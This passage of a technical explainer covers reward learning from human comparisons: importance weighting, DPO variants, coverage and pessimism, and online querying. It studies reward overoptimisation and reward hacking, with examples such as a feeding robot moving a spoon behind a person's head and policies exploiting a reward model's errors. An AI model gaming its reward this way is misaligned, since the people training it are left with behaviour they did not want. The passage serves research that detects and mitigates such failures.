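This gets much worse for long segments, because the ratios multiply across steps. If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely as the old one to take each action in a 64-step segment, the segment's weight is $1.1^{64}\approx446$. A pair of such segments has a weight of $446^2$, or nearly 200,000.

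Few segments are that extreme, but reweighting shrinks the effective sample even when the policies differ only slightly. Suppose each step offers two actions, and the old policy takes them equally often while the new one takes them 55 and 45 per cent of the time. The average squared weight is then 1.01 per step. For pairs of 64-step segments, the effective sample is $1.01^{-128}$, or 28 per cent, of the real one. For pairs of 1,000-token answers with the same change at each token, it is about one comparison in 440 million.

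Practical methods therefore make the weights less extreme, either by capping them or by *flattening* them, which means raising them to a power below 1. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same tradeoff in the policy updates of language models, where raw ratios make training unstable but bounding them introduces bias.

Large neural networks can also make the weights irrelevant. Experiments in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) used weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a clear effect early in training, but for most ratios the result eventually became indistinguishable from unweighted training. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) analysed this theoretically for networks that can separate the training data, which for a reward model means ordering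 every recorded pair correctly. Penalising large parameters restores some of the effect, and a reward model trained on each comparison only once may finish training before the effect disappears.

### Overoptimisation as a change of policy

Ackermann and colleagues use importance weighting to counter *overoptimisation*, in which the reward model's scores keep rising during reinforcement learning while quality as people would judge it stalls or falls. Here the old policy is the initial one, $\pi^1$, which generates the compared answers, and the new policies are the later versions that training produces.

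Suppose there is unlimited data. Let $\theta^\circ$ be the reward-model parameters with the lowest loss on pairs from $\pi^1$, and $\theta^*$ those with the lowest loss on pairs from the current policy $\pi^i$. By definition,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi^i}(\theta^\circ)\ \ge\ \mathcal{L}_{\pi^i}(\theta^*)$$

and in general the two sides are equal only at the first update, when the policies are the same. More comparisons from $\pi^1$ bring the estimate closer to $\theta^\circ$, which is the wrong target. In statistical terms, the estimate is *inconsistent*. The policy then follows the wrong reward, so even unlimited data and unlimited training may not lead to the best policy.

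The inconsistency argument depends on misspecification, as Ackermann and colleagues state. Pukdee and colleagues' result implies that if some parameters matched the true preferences, those parameters would be best for every policy. A reward model may also fail on a later policy because it has seen too few relevant comparisons. The argument does not cover that case, and weighting may then do more harm than good because it reduces the effective sample size.

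With weights, the estimate $\tilde\theta$ approaches the right target. If the loss on one comparison never exceeds $C$ and no weight exceeds $W$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi^i}(\tilde\theta)-\mathcal{L}_{\pi^i}(\theta^*)\ \le\ 4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N+W C\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons. The term $\mathfrak{R}_N$ (the Rademacher complexity) measures how easily the fitted class can match random noise, and it shrinks as $N$ grows. Both terms go to zero with enough data, but $W$ multiplies them. Since the second term falls with the square root of $N$, keeping it constant takes $W^2$ times as many comparisons. That is 16 times as many for the maximum weight of 4 in the length example, and about 40 billion times as many for the pair of 64-step segments with a weight of nearly 200,000. The theorem guarantees accuracy in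 the long run, but says little about a dataset of ordinary size.

Ideally, the reward model would be refitted after every policy update, but this would take too much compute, so Ackermann and colleagues work in stages. The first stage is ordinary reinforcement learning with the original reward model. After 100,000 samples, they compute how likely the current policy is to write each old answer, derive the weights, and refit the reward model on the old comparisons. They then make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, because the refitted reward model should be accurate near this policy. Finally, they reset the optimiser and the value network, which predicts future reward, and continue training. Each further stage repeats these steps with the same comparisons.

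Frequent refitting can make even a crude reward useful. In the length example, the reward would favour longer answers when the policy's answers were too short and shorter ones when they were too long, which would keep them near length 2.

The paper's toy task works on this principle. An action is a point in a square, and the true reward is a wavy surface with many peaks. The reward model is a network with one hidden layer of four units, far too small to represent the whole surface. With the original reward model, the true reward rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the initial samples. When the reward model was refit with unflattened weights after every 200,000 samples, the policy came close to the optimum in three stages.

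### Results for summaries and chat

For the language experiments, Ackermann and colleagues had models summarise Reddit posts or answer short chatbot requests. A large "gold" reward model replaced human judges, both to pick the preferred answer in each of 278,496 pairs written by the first policy and to evaluate the final policies. It always chose the answer it scored higher, so the learned reward model could not match its choices exactly with finite scores and was misspecified in at least this respect.

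The table shows how often the gold model preferred a trained model's answer to the reference answer in the dataset. Pythia and Qwen are families of openly available language models, and the number after each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. Standard reinforcement learning means PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), except for Pythia 6.9B, which was trained with the related GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization).

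| Task and model | DPO | Standard reinforcement learning | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

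On summaries, PPO and three stages each generated 300,000 samples, so their comparison is fair in training length. Two stages generated only 200,000. The first row averages three full repetitions, with standard deviations of 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for three stages, so the gain of nearly 11 points is unlikely to be chance. The other rows are single runs. The 28-point gain for Pythia 2.8B is probably partly due to a bad PPO run, since PPO did worse there than with the smaller Pythia model. The gains in chat are about 3 points.

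The three-stage method also outperformed PPO when GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial language model, provided both the verdicts and the evaluation, winning 70.4 per cent of comparisons to PPO's 57.0 per cent. In a single run with Pythia 1B, increasing the number of stages from three to five raised the win rate slightly, from 71.7 to 74.9 per cent. The extra computation was modest, at 653 minutes compared with 549 for PPO, because generating new answers takes much longer than refitting the reward model.

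### How much the weights contribute

The staged method clearly works, but the weights may contribute little to its success. In the language experiments, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001. A pair that is $e^{50}$ times as likely under the new policy then has a weight of $e^{0.05}\approx1.05$, and one that is $e^{50}$ times less likely has a weight of 0.95. In the main experiments, they also replaced the old probability in the denominator with a mixture of 90% old and 10% new. This limits the ratio to 10 before the exponent is applied, and the final weight to $10^{0.001}\approx1.002$. The refitted reward model therefore minimised nearly the same loss as the original one.

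Ackermann and colleagues describe the exponent as roughly equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the per-token ratios. But the answers in the chat task have 106 tokens, so a geometric mean would require an exponent of about 0.009 for one answer or 0.005 for a pair. The exponent they used flattens the weights five to nine times as much as a geometric mean would.

They also tried larger exponents with two stages and without the mixture. The win rates were 74.3, 70.0, 74.3 and 72.2 per cent for exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03, compared with 64.4 for PPO. At 0.03, the pair in the example above would have a weight of 4.5, so the weights were no longer negligible, yet the win rate shows no trend with the exponent. They did not include the most informative control, refitting the reward model with every weight equal to 1. Refitting alone could help, because a second network trained on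 the same data makes somewhat different errors, and the policy has learned to exploit only the first network's.

Another test separates the effects of the method's parts, with one Pythia 1B run per variant. PPO reached 59.6 per cent. Resetting the value network and the optimiser brought it to 60.0. Changing only the KL reference, with the original reward model and no weights, brought it to 67.5. The full method reached 68.6 with two stages and 71.7 with three. Ackermann and colleagues do not give the lengths of these runs. If the run with the new KL reference was as long as the three-stage run, refitting and weighting together added 4.2 points. If it was only as long as the two-stage run, they added 1.1 points, which is less than the variation between repetitions in the main experiment.

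Later work gives more reason to credit the KL reference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of summarisation task, with a fixed reward model and no importance weights. Periodically moving the reference to the current policy raised Pythia 1B's win rate from 62.2 to 78.1 per cent with GRPO, Pythia 2.8B's from 68.5 to 76.4, and Qwen 2.5 0.5B's from 54.1 to 70.2. Qwen 2.5 1.5B did not benefit, going from 82.5 to 82.0. The set-ups differ somewhat, but Pythia 1B's 78.1 per cent is higher than the weighted method achieved with a Pythia model of the same size.

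In theory, moving the reference policy is equivalent to weakening the KL penalty. After $i$ resets, the ideal policy is the one that a penalty of strength $\beta/i$ towards the first policy would give. Yet no fixed penalty matched the results of moving the reference. The proposed explanation is that long training between resets leads the policy to flat regions of the reward, where small changes to the policy hardly affect the score. Sharp peaks in the score are often errors of the reward model. In a run with Pythia 1B, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own answers as the policy settled into a flat region, even though the reward model itself did not change.

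Other papers use moving references for different reasons. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) recommends them in very long training runs, where the KL term otherwise comes to dominate the loss and progress slows. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that algorithms of this type can reach the optimum without losing the starting model's coverage of good answers, if they solve each stage accurately enough. Neither benefit requires importance weights. On present evidence, moving the reference explains most of the gain in language models, and the best evidence that the weights themselves help still comes from the toy task.

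### Weights in DPO

DPO has no reward model to refit, but weights can go directly into its loss. *Weighted Preference Optimization* (WPO), from Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), multiplies each pair's DPO loss by $\pi(y^+\mid x)\,\pi(y^-\mid x)$, where $\pi$ is the current policy. It uses this product because each recorded pair would appear in proportion to it if we repeatedly sampled pairs of answers from the current policy and kept only those already labelled in the dataset. The weights change as the policy changes, but training treats them as constants when computing gradients.

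The product is tiny for long texts, so Zhou and colleagues use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead. They also correct for the fact that a model is more certain about some texts than others. In the default version, the weight of an answer with $n$ tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$ is

$$w=\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{p_t(y_t)}{\sum_v p_t(v)^2}\Big)^{1/n}$$

where $p_t(v)$ is the probability that the policy gives to token $v$ at position $t$, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The denominator is the probability that a token sampled from the policy would have on average, so answers typical of the policy get weights near 1.

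Zhou and colleagues tested WPO on AlpacaEval 2, in which an automatic judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4-turbo. Other models had written the training answers. After adjustment for length, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had a win rate of 20.6 per cent with DPO and 24.4 per cent with WPO. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the rates were 28.2 and 33.8 per cent. With WPO but without its correction for certainty, the Mistral model reached only 22.0 per cent.

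Ackermann and colleagues object that WPO leaves out the denominator of the importance weight. Suppose the source produces answer $A$ 10 per cent of the time and answer $B$ 1 per cent, and the current policy produces each 5 per cent of the time. The correct factors are 0.5 for $A$ and 5 for $B$. WPO gives both the same factor, so $A$ remains ten times as common as $B$ in the weighted data. WPO's weights would be right, up to a constant, only if the source produced every possible answer equally often, which no useful language model does.

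WPO can still be a reasonable choice when the source's probabilities are unknown, as Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge. Zhou and colleagues trained on answers from GPT-4 and several other models, for which the true weights would have been hard to obtain. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, however, WPO beat DPO in three of the six cases in the table above and lost in the other three, including both chat tasks.

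One of Zhou and colleagues' tests casts doubt on the idea that WPO works by correcting the distribution. A true importance weight includes both answers, but weighting only the rejected answer gave about the same results as full WPO, while weighting only the preferred one was usually worse than plain DPO. Perhaps the benefit comes mainly from pushing down less on texts that the policy would rarely write. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026), which uses WPO for speech synthesis, notes that the weights change how much each pair counts but keep DPO's objective. Training can therefore still widen the gap between two answers by making both less likely.

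*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) restores the denominator of the importance weight. If the reference model wrote the answers, the weight of a pair is $g(x,y^+)\,g(x,y^-)$, the product of the factors by which training has changed the two answers' probabilities. DPO already computes both factors, so the weight adds almost no computation. Nguyen and colleagues cap it to control the variance. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the HH-RLHF data, the win rate against the preferred answers, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 71.1 per cent with DPO to 74.0 per cent. On AlpacaEval 2, it rose from 5.8 to 6.3 per cent.

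These weights may do more to slow training than to correct for the change in policy. As training went on, the average ratio fell because the policy became less likely to write the recorded answers. The old comparisons therefore had less influence, and the policy stopped changing before it got worse, which Nguyen and colleagues compare to early stopping. The weights were also inexact in the HH-RLHF test, because the denominator came from Nguyen and colleagues' own Llama model rather than from the Anthropic assistants that had written the answers.

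### Unknown sources, absent answers and wrong verdicts

Exact weights require the source's probability for every recorded answer. Public datasets often mix answers from many models, some of which are available only through a commercial service. Even when the model is known, the probabilities depend on its sampling settings. A lower temperature, for example, makes likely tokens more likely. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* deals with a subtler problem, in which the generation and training software assign different probabilities to the same tokens. The safest solution is to save the probabilities when the model generates the answers.

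If nobody saved them, a substitute model can estimate them. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, suggest training a language model to imitate all the recorded answers, and they limit the damage if it does so badly. Their method estimates how often the target policy's answers would beat the source's. It uses a preference model $\hat g(y,y')$, which predicts the probability that $y$ beats $y'$, and the estimated ratio $\hat w(y)=\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)/\hat\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)$. For a recorded pair $y_1,y_2$, with $z=1$ if $y_1$ won and $z=0$ otherwise, the estimate is

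$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{new}}}\big[\hat g(y,y_1)+\hat g(y,y_2)\big]+\tfrac12\big(\hat w(y_1)-\hat w(y_2)\big)\big(z-\hat g(y_1,y_2)\big)$$

averaged over the data. The first term is the preference model's prediction for new answers, and the second uses the recorded verdicts to correct it. If the preference model is right, its errors $z-\hat g$ average to zero, so wrong weights do no systematic harm. If the weights are right, the second term cancels the preference model's bias. The remaining bias is at most of the order of the product of the two errors, so errors of 20 and 10 per cent would leave one of roughly 2 per cent.

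Xu and colleagues tested this on synthetic film reviews, where the true answer was 68.1 per cent. With a random preference model and the wrong source model, the error hardly fell after 800 comparisons, but correcting either model reduced it substantially. The guarantee assumes that the ratios have an upper limit, and Xu and colleagues clip them in training, so the method still depends on the source having written answers similar to the target's. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) avoids source probabilities by using an ensemble of models pessimistically.

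Reweighting multiplies the loss on each recorded comparison, so it cannot account for answers that are missing from the data. Ackermann and colleagues point out that a language model gives every possible text some probability, so in theory the old policy could have written anything. But a text with a probability of $10^{-50}$ will not appear among 278,496 pairs. Some common sampling settings also exclude unlikely tokens, which makes the probability of many texts exactly zero. The weights then cover only part of the new policy's behaviour. An average weight well below 1 is a rough warning of this. If the old data could include only 30 per cent of the pairs that the new policy produces, the average would be about 0.3. An average near 1 does not show that coverage is complete, because a few huge weights can hide a gap. Filling the gap requires new comparisons.

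Reweighting also leaves the raters' verdicts unchanged. In the length example, every verdict on lengths 2 and 3 counts four times after reweighting, including the mistaken ones. If the mistakes are random, this only adds noise. But if raters consistently prefer confident falsehoods, and training has made the policy more likely to produce them, reweighting gives more influence to the old comparisons in which raters rewarded a falsehood. The refitted reward model then learns the raters' mistake more thoroughly than the original did.

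## Behaviour that the comparisons never show

Suppose there are three answers, A, B and C, and the source model only ever writes A and B. People prefer A to B 73 per cent of the time. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on $r(A)-r(B)$, and it is lowest when that difference is about 1. C's score does not appear in the loss, so a reward model that gives C a score of −100 fits the data as well as one that gives it 100. More comparisons of A with B would not help, and neither would importance weights, because there is no comparison with C to reweight. In a neural network, C's score depends on how the network generalises from A and B.

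An optimiser that maximises the score chooses C whenever the guess for C is higher than A's score. The KL penalty only partly prevents this. Suppose another model wrote the compared answers, and the starting model writes C once in 1,000 answers and otherwise writes A and B equally often. Let A score 1 and B score 0, with $\beta=0.5$. If the guess for C is 0, the best policy under the penalty writes C 0.02 per cent of the time. This rises to 9 per cent if the guess is 3 and 84 per cent if it is 5. All three guesses fit the comparisons equally well, and C may be the worst of the three answers.

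### Measuring coverage

A *coverage coefficient* measures how much of the target policy's behaviour the data include. The simplest one is the largest importance weight of any single answer,

$$C=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the target policy and $\mu$ is the source. If the source writes A, B and C 50, 45 and 5 per cent of the time, and the target writes them 10, 30 and 60 per cent of the time, the ratios are 0.2, 0.67 and 12, so $C=12$. The reward model's mean squared error on the target's answers is then at most 12 times its error on the source's. An error of 0.45 on answer C alone reaches that limit, because the mean squared error is 0.01 under the source and 0.12 under the target. If the source never writes C, the coefficient is infinite.

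This coefficient treats every answer as unrelated to every other, but a reward model can learn about one answer from comparisons of others. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define a coefficient that takes this into account. Let $r^*$ be the true reward, $\mathcal{G}$ the fitted class, and $e_r(\tau,\tau')=[r^*(\tau)-r^*(\tau')]-[r(\tau)-r(\tau')]$ the error that a reward $r$ makes on a pair of trajectories. Then

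$$C_r=\max\left\{0,\ \sup_{r\in\mathcal{G}}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{\text{tar}},\,\tau'\sim\mu_{\text{ref}}}\big[e_r(\tau,\tau')\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu_0,\,\tau'\sim\mu_1}\big[e_r(\tau,\tau')^2\big]}}\right\}$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the sources of the two compared trajectories and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ is a baseline that one can choose freely. The formula searches for a reward that undervalues the target policy a lot while making only small errors on the compared pairs. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) restates it for prompts and answers.

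In the length example, suppose people only compare length 2 with length 1, the target policy always writes length 3, and the baseline is length 1. If the reward is $\theta$ times length, an error of $\delta$ in $\theta$ produces an error of $\delta$ on the compared pair and $2\delta$ between lengths 3 and 1, so $C_r=2$. If each length has its own score, nothing limits the error on length 3 and $C_r$ is infinite. (Connectivity would be zero in that case.)

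The low coefficient for the linear class is only useful if the true reward is linear, and here it isn't. People prefer length 2 to length 1, so the linear fit gives length 3 the highest score, although people like it no better than length 1. A restrictive reward class therefore makes coverage look better by assuming how people would rate behaviour that the comparisons don't include.

### Pessimism

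One response to missing behaviour is *pessimism*, judging each policy by the lowest reward consistent with the comparisons. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that this can succeed where the ordinary estimate fails. They assume that verdicts follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the true reward is $\theta^*\cdot\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is a known list of $d$ features and $\theta^*$ is a list of weights, both bounded in magnitude. There is no KL penalty, so the ordinary method picks the answer with the highest estimated reward.

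Their counterexample has four answers. To make it concrete, suppose an answer may contain jargon, which subtracts 1 point, and a worked example, which adds 0.1.

| Answer | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Jargon and example | −0.9 | $n-1$ against jargon only |
| Jargon only | −1.0 | $n-1$ against jargon and example, 1 against neither |
| Neither | 0 | 1 against jargon only |
| Example only | 0.1 | None |

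A single verdict carries all the information about jargon. With probability 27 per cent, the judge prefers the answer with jargon to the plain one. The ordinary estimate then gives jargon a positive weight, and the policy chooses an answer that is at least 1 point worse than the best. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least 0.1 for every $n>1$. (The number of informative comparisons stays at one as $n$ grows. A source that supplied them at a fixed rate would eventually correct the mistake.)

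The pessimistic method subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each answer's estimated reward. With 1,000 comparisons, the allowance for an answer with both jargon and an example is about 32 times that for an answer with only an example. The example-only answer has a small allowance, even though nobody compared it with anything, because 999 comparisons measure the value of adding an example. The method therefore avoids jargon, and its loss is at most a constant times $\log(1/\delta)/\sqrt n$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

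The general theorem states that, with the same probability, the pessimistic policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le c\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2}\ \cdot\ \Big\|(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\phi(x,\pi^*(x))-v\big]\Big\|$$

Here $J$ is average true reward, $\pi^*$ is the best policy, $c$ is a constant, $B$ limits the size of the weights, and $\gamma$ depends on how large rewards can be. The matrix $\Sigma$ measures how much the features varied between the compared answers, $\lambda>0$ keeps it invertible, and $v$ is any fixed baseline. The last factor is the coverage term, which is large if the best policy's answers differ from the baseline in ways that the compared answers rarely differed from each other. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

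Pessimism does not reveal the value of missing behaviour. If C is the best of the three answers at the start of this section, a pessimistic policy will still avoid it. The theorem holds with any other policy in place of $\pi^*$, so it guarantees a policy nearly as good as the best one that the data cover. Pessimism does not correct misspecification either. With enough comparisons of lengths 1 and 2, every linear reward that remains plausible gives length 3 the highest score.

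The method is also hard to apply to neural networks. For nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues' error bound has a term that does not shrink with more data. They suggest that the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model is a rough substitute for pessimism.

### Comparing whole trajectories

Zhan and colleagues extend pessimism to general reward classes and to robot trajectories. Their method finds the reward that makes the recorded verdicts most probable, keeps every reward in the class that fits nearly as well, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across those rewards. It measures each policy's value relative to the baseline $\mu_{\text{ref}}$, since comparisons determine only differences in reward.

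The theorem assumes that the probability of a verdict is an increasing function $\Phi$ of the difference in true reward, that the class contains the true reward, that all rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, and that the method knows how the world responds to actions. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi_{\text{tar}})-J(\hat\pi)\le\sqrt{\frac{c\,C_r^2\,\kappa^2\log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)}{N}}$$

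where $N$ is the number of comparisons, $\mathcal{N}$ measures the size of the reward class, and $\kappa$ is 1 divided by the smallest slope of $\Phi$. For the logistic function with $r_{\max}=5$, $\kappa$ is about 150, because verdicts on very unequal trajectories are nearly certain and carry little information. If the target policy is the baseline itself, then $C_r=0$. Choosing the data's own source as the baseline therefore guarantees a result at least as good as the source, apart from the error in estimating its average reward.

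Long trajectories make coverage much harder. Suppose the source chooses between two actions with equal probability at each of 64 steps, while the target always takes the first action. At each step, the target is only twice as likely as the source to take the first action. Over all 64 steps, the target is $2^{64}$, or about $1.8\times10^{19}$, times as likely to take the first action every time, so the source will practically never produce the target's trajectory.

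A simple reward can still be learnable from such data. If the reward is a constant times the number of first actions, $C_r$ is only 5.7, because that number varies across the source's trajectories. If the reward may be any function of the whole trajectory, $C_r$ is about 3 billion. Zhan and colleagues prove that good coverage at each step is not enough in general, because in some cases no method's expected loss falls to zero however many comparisons it has, even when the true reward is a sum over steps. When people compare single actions in the same state, coverage of states and actions can be enough, although the theorem for that case also requires the best action to be clearly better than the others in most states.

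### Why DPO needs broader coverage

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO with reinforcement learning on a learned reward. It calls reinforcement learning "online" because the policy writes new answers during training, but in this setting nobody judges those answers. Both methods use the same fixed comparisons between answers written by the starting model, and the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model with a bounded true reward.

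They consider two coverage conditions:

- *Global coverage*: for every possible policy $\pi$, the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ never exceeds $C_{\text{glo}}$.
- *Local coverage*: the ratio never exceeds $C_{\text{loc}}$ for policies whose average KL divergence from the starting model is below a limit.

Suppose the reward that a DPO policy implies has a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$ on the starting model's answers. With global coverage, the policy's objective (reward minus the KL penalty) falls short of the best policy's by at most order $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt\varepsilon$. Without global coverage, a policy can meet the same error bound and still have an objective of minus infinity.

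The proof uses three answers, and the starting model never writes the third. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and the implied reward is 0.1 too low for each of the first two. Each of their probabilities is then $e^{-0.1/0.1}\approx0.37$ times what it should be. The remaining 63 per cent of the probability goes to the third answer, which makes the KL penalty infinite. The DPO loss doesn't change, because it depends only on the ratio of the first two answers' probabilities.

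Reinforcement learning avoids the problem if the learned reward also always stays between $-R'$ and $R'$. The policy's KL divergence from the starting model is then at most $2R'/\beta$, so local coverage within that limit is enough. The shortfall is at most of order $C_{\text{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the reward model's error.

Global coverage is unrealistic for language models. One possible policy always writes the answer that is least likely under the starting model, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ is at least the number of possible answers, which is about $10^{529}$ for 100-token strings from the Japanese chatbot. But $C_{\text{loc}}$ may also be enormous. A policy with a KL divergence of 5 from the starting model can write an answer 10 per cent of the time even if the starting model is around $e^{50}$ times less likely to write it. The theorems show that DPO can fail where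 reinforcement learning has a guarantee, but they don't show that either guarantee is useful at practical scale.

DPO's extrapolation can also help. In another of Song and colleagues' examples, three answers have features that lie on a straight line, and the starting model writes each a third of the time. Suppose their true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, people compare only the first two, and $\beta=1$. DPO then gives the three answers probabilities of 9, 24 and 67 per cent. Both compared answers become less likely, and the best answer, which nobody compared, becomes the most likely. If the third answer's true reward were −2, DPO would still learn the same policy, because the comparison data would be the same.

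Song and colleagues' method, HyPO, adds a KL penalty to DPO, calculated on answers sampled from the current policy. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, this raised the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model from 44.4 to 50.5 per cent, while its KL divergence from the starting model fell from 69 to 49. HyPO therefore gets some of the benefit of sampling from the current policy without new preference labels, though Song and colleagues note that reinforcement learning with PPO still achieved higher win rates.

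### Rewards that pass the test and fail in use

Developers normally check a reward model on comparisons held out of training. If these come from the same source as the training data, they lack the same behaviour. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) uses the term *reward misidentification* for a learned reward that does well on held-out comparisons but leads to poor behaviour once a policy optimises it.

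Researchers trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks, each on 52,326 comparisons labelled using a known true reward. They then trained policies on either the learned or the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
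| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In every task, the learned reward was higher for the failing policy trained on it than for the successful policy, so poor optimisation did not cause the failures. In the reaching task, for example, the failing policy scored 45.0 and the successful one scored 3.4.

Much of the error in the feeding task came from how the trajectories were generated. Tien and colleagues added various amounts of noise to an expert policy, and most of the resulting trajectories approached the mouth from the front. Let $d$ be the spoon's position along the line through the mouth, positive in front of it and negative behind. A reward of $-|d|$ is highest when the spoon is at the mouth. A reward of $-d$ ranks positions in front of the mouth the same way, but keeps rising as the spoon moves behind the person's head. The learned reward resembled $-d$, and the robot moved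 the spoon towards the back of the head. The held-out trajectories also mostly approached from the front, so they could hardly reveal the mistake.

Other sources of trajectories do not necessarily solve this. Tien and colleagues also tried saved versions of a policy from different stages of training, which gave similar or worse results than the noisy expert. In the reaching task, removing joint angles and speeds from the reward model's inputs greatly improved the policy, although these have no direct effect on the true reward. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) compares such failures to an agent in the video game CoinRun, which may learn to run right instead of getting the coin because the coin is always on the right.

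### New comparisons from the current policy

The direct remedy is to let the current policy act and ask people to compare the results. If the feeding robot starts moving the spoon behind the head, a judge will see this and reject it. Without such corrections, training can fail, as it did for the Pong agents described earlier when all comparisons came from the start of training. For language models, using self-generated answers has a separate advantage in safety data, where an answer's source can reveal how it was judged.

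The choice of behaviours to compare also matters. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that robot-learning programs often have people compare behaviour that the current policy no longer produces. These programs store past trajectories and can draw pairs from any of them. Many select the pairs on which several reward models' predictions differ most, and comparing those pairs may improve the reward overall but do little for the current policy.

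Hu and colleagues first demonstrated this *query-policy misalignment* with a point that had to move from one position in a square to another across it. They allowed only eight comparisons of five-step segments. When pairs were chosen at random or by disagreement, most of the segments came from outside the region that the current policy visited, and learning was slower than with recent segments.

Their method, QPA, collects comparisons only on recent trajectories, usually the last ten. It also takes half of the policy's training data from recent trajectories and cuts each judged segment into many shorter ones. The table compares QPA with PEBBLE and SURF, which choose pairs by disagreement. Scores are averages over five runs, and a program judged the pairs using the true reward.

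| Task | Judgements | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 60 | 205 | 544 | 672 | 949 |
| Two-legged walking | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Two-legged walking | 150 | 571 | 830 | 862 | 949 |
| Four-legged running | 600 | 167 | 342 | 404 | 660 |
| Four-legged running | 1,000 | 410 | 431 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid standing | 5,000 | 28 | 45 | 79 | 503 |
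| Humanoid standing | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |

In the walking task, QPA did better with 60 judgements than PEBBLE did with 150. Many of the other differences are small compared with the variation between runs. For four-legged running with 1,000 judgements, the standard deviations were 114 for PEBBLE and 139 for QPA.

QPA makes three changes at once, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the choice of questions, but two other tests do. Restricting PEBBLE's questions to recent trajectories, with no other change, improved it considerably on three tasks, and QPA got worse when 20 or 50 per cent of its questions drew on all stored trajectories. QPA also beat PEBBLE in a test with 100 judgements from two people.

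Recent behaviour matters because reward errors affect the current policy's value only where that policy goes. If the reward is off by $\varepsilon$ on average there, the policy's estimated value is off by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, plus any error in the value estimate itself, where $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards. With $\gamma=0.99$, the reward error contributes at most $100\varepsilon$. Errors elsewhere can still mislead the search for a better policy.

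Labelling can take a lot of human work. The humanoid barely learned to stand after 5,000 judgements, whichever method was used to choose the questions. For a chatbot, people must keep judging its responses as the model changes, as they did in the helpful-assistant project described earlier.

Song and colleagues cite a 2024 study of language models in which Tang and colleagues repeatedly found that online methods outperformed offline ones. After testing several explanations, Tang and colleagues concluded that sampling from the current policy was indispensable. This finding supports training on the model's own answers, but is weaker evidence for paying people to judge them, because "online" methods often score new answers with a reward model fitted to old comparisons.

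### When the current policy is too narrow

A policy that nearly always does the same thing produces uninformative comparisons. If a chatbot writes answer A 98 per cent of the time and B 2 per cent, only about 39 of every 1,000 pairs contain two different answers to compare. If it never writes C, its comparisons provide no more information about C than the old data did. Hu and colleagues met a version of this problem when they reduced the store of recent trajectories from ten to five. Performance did not always improve, probably because the segments were too similar. QPA relies on its learning algorithm to keep trying varied actions, and it did worse without the term that encourages this.

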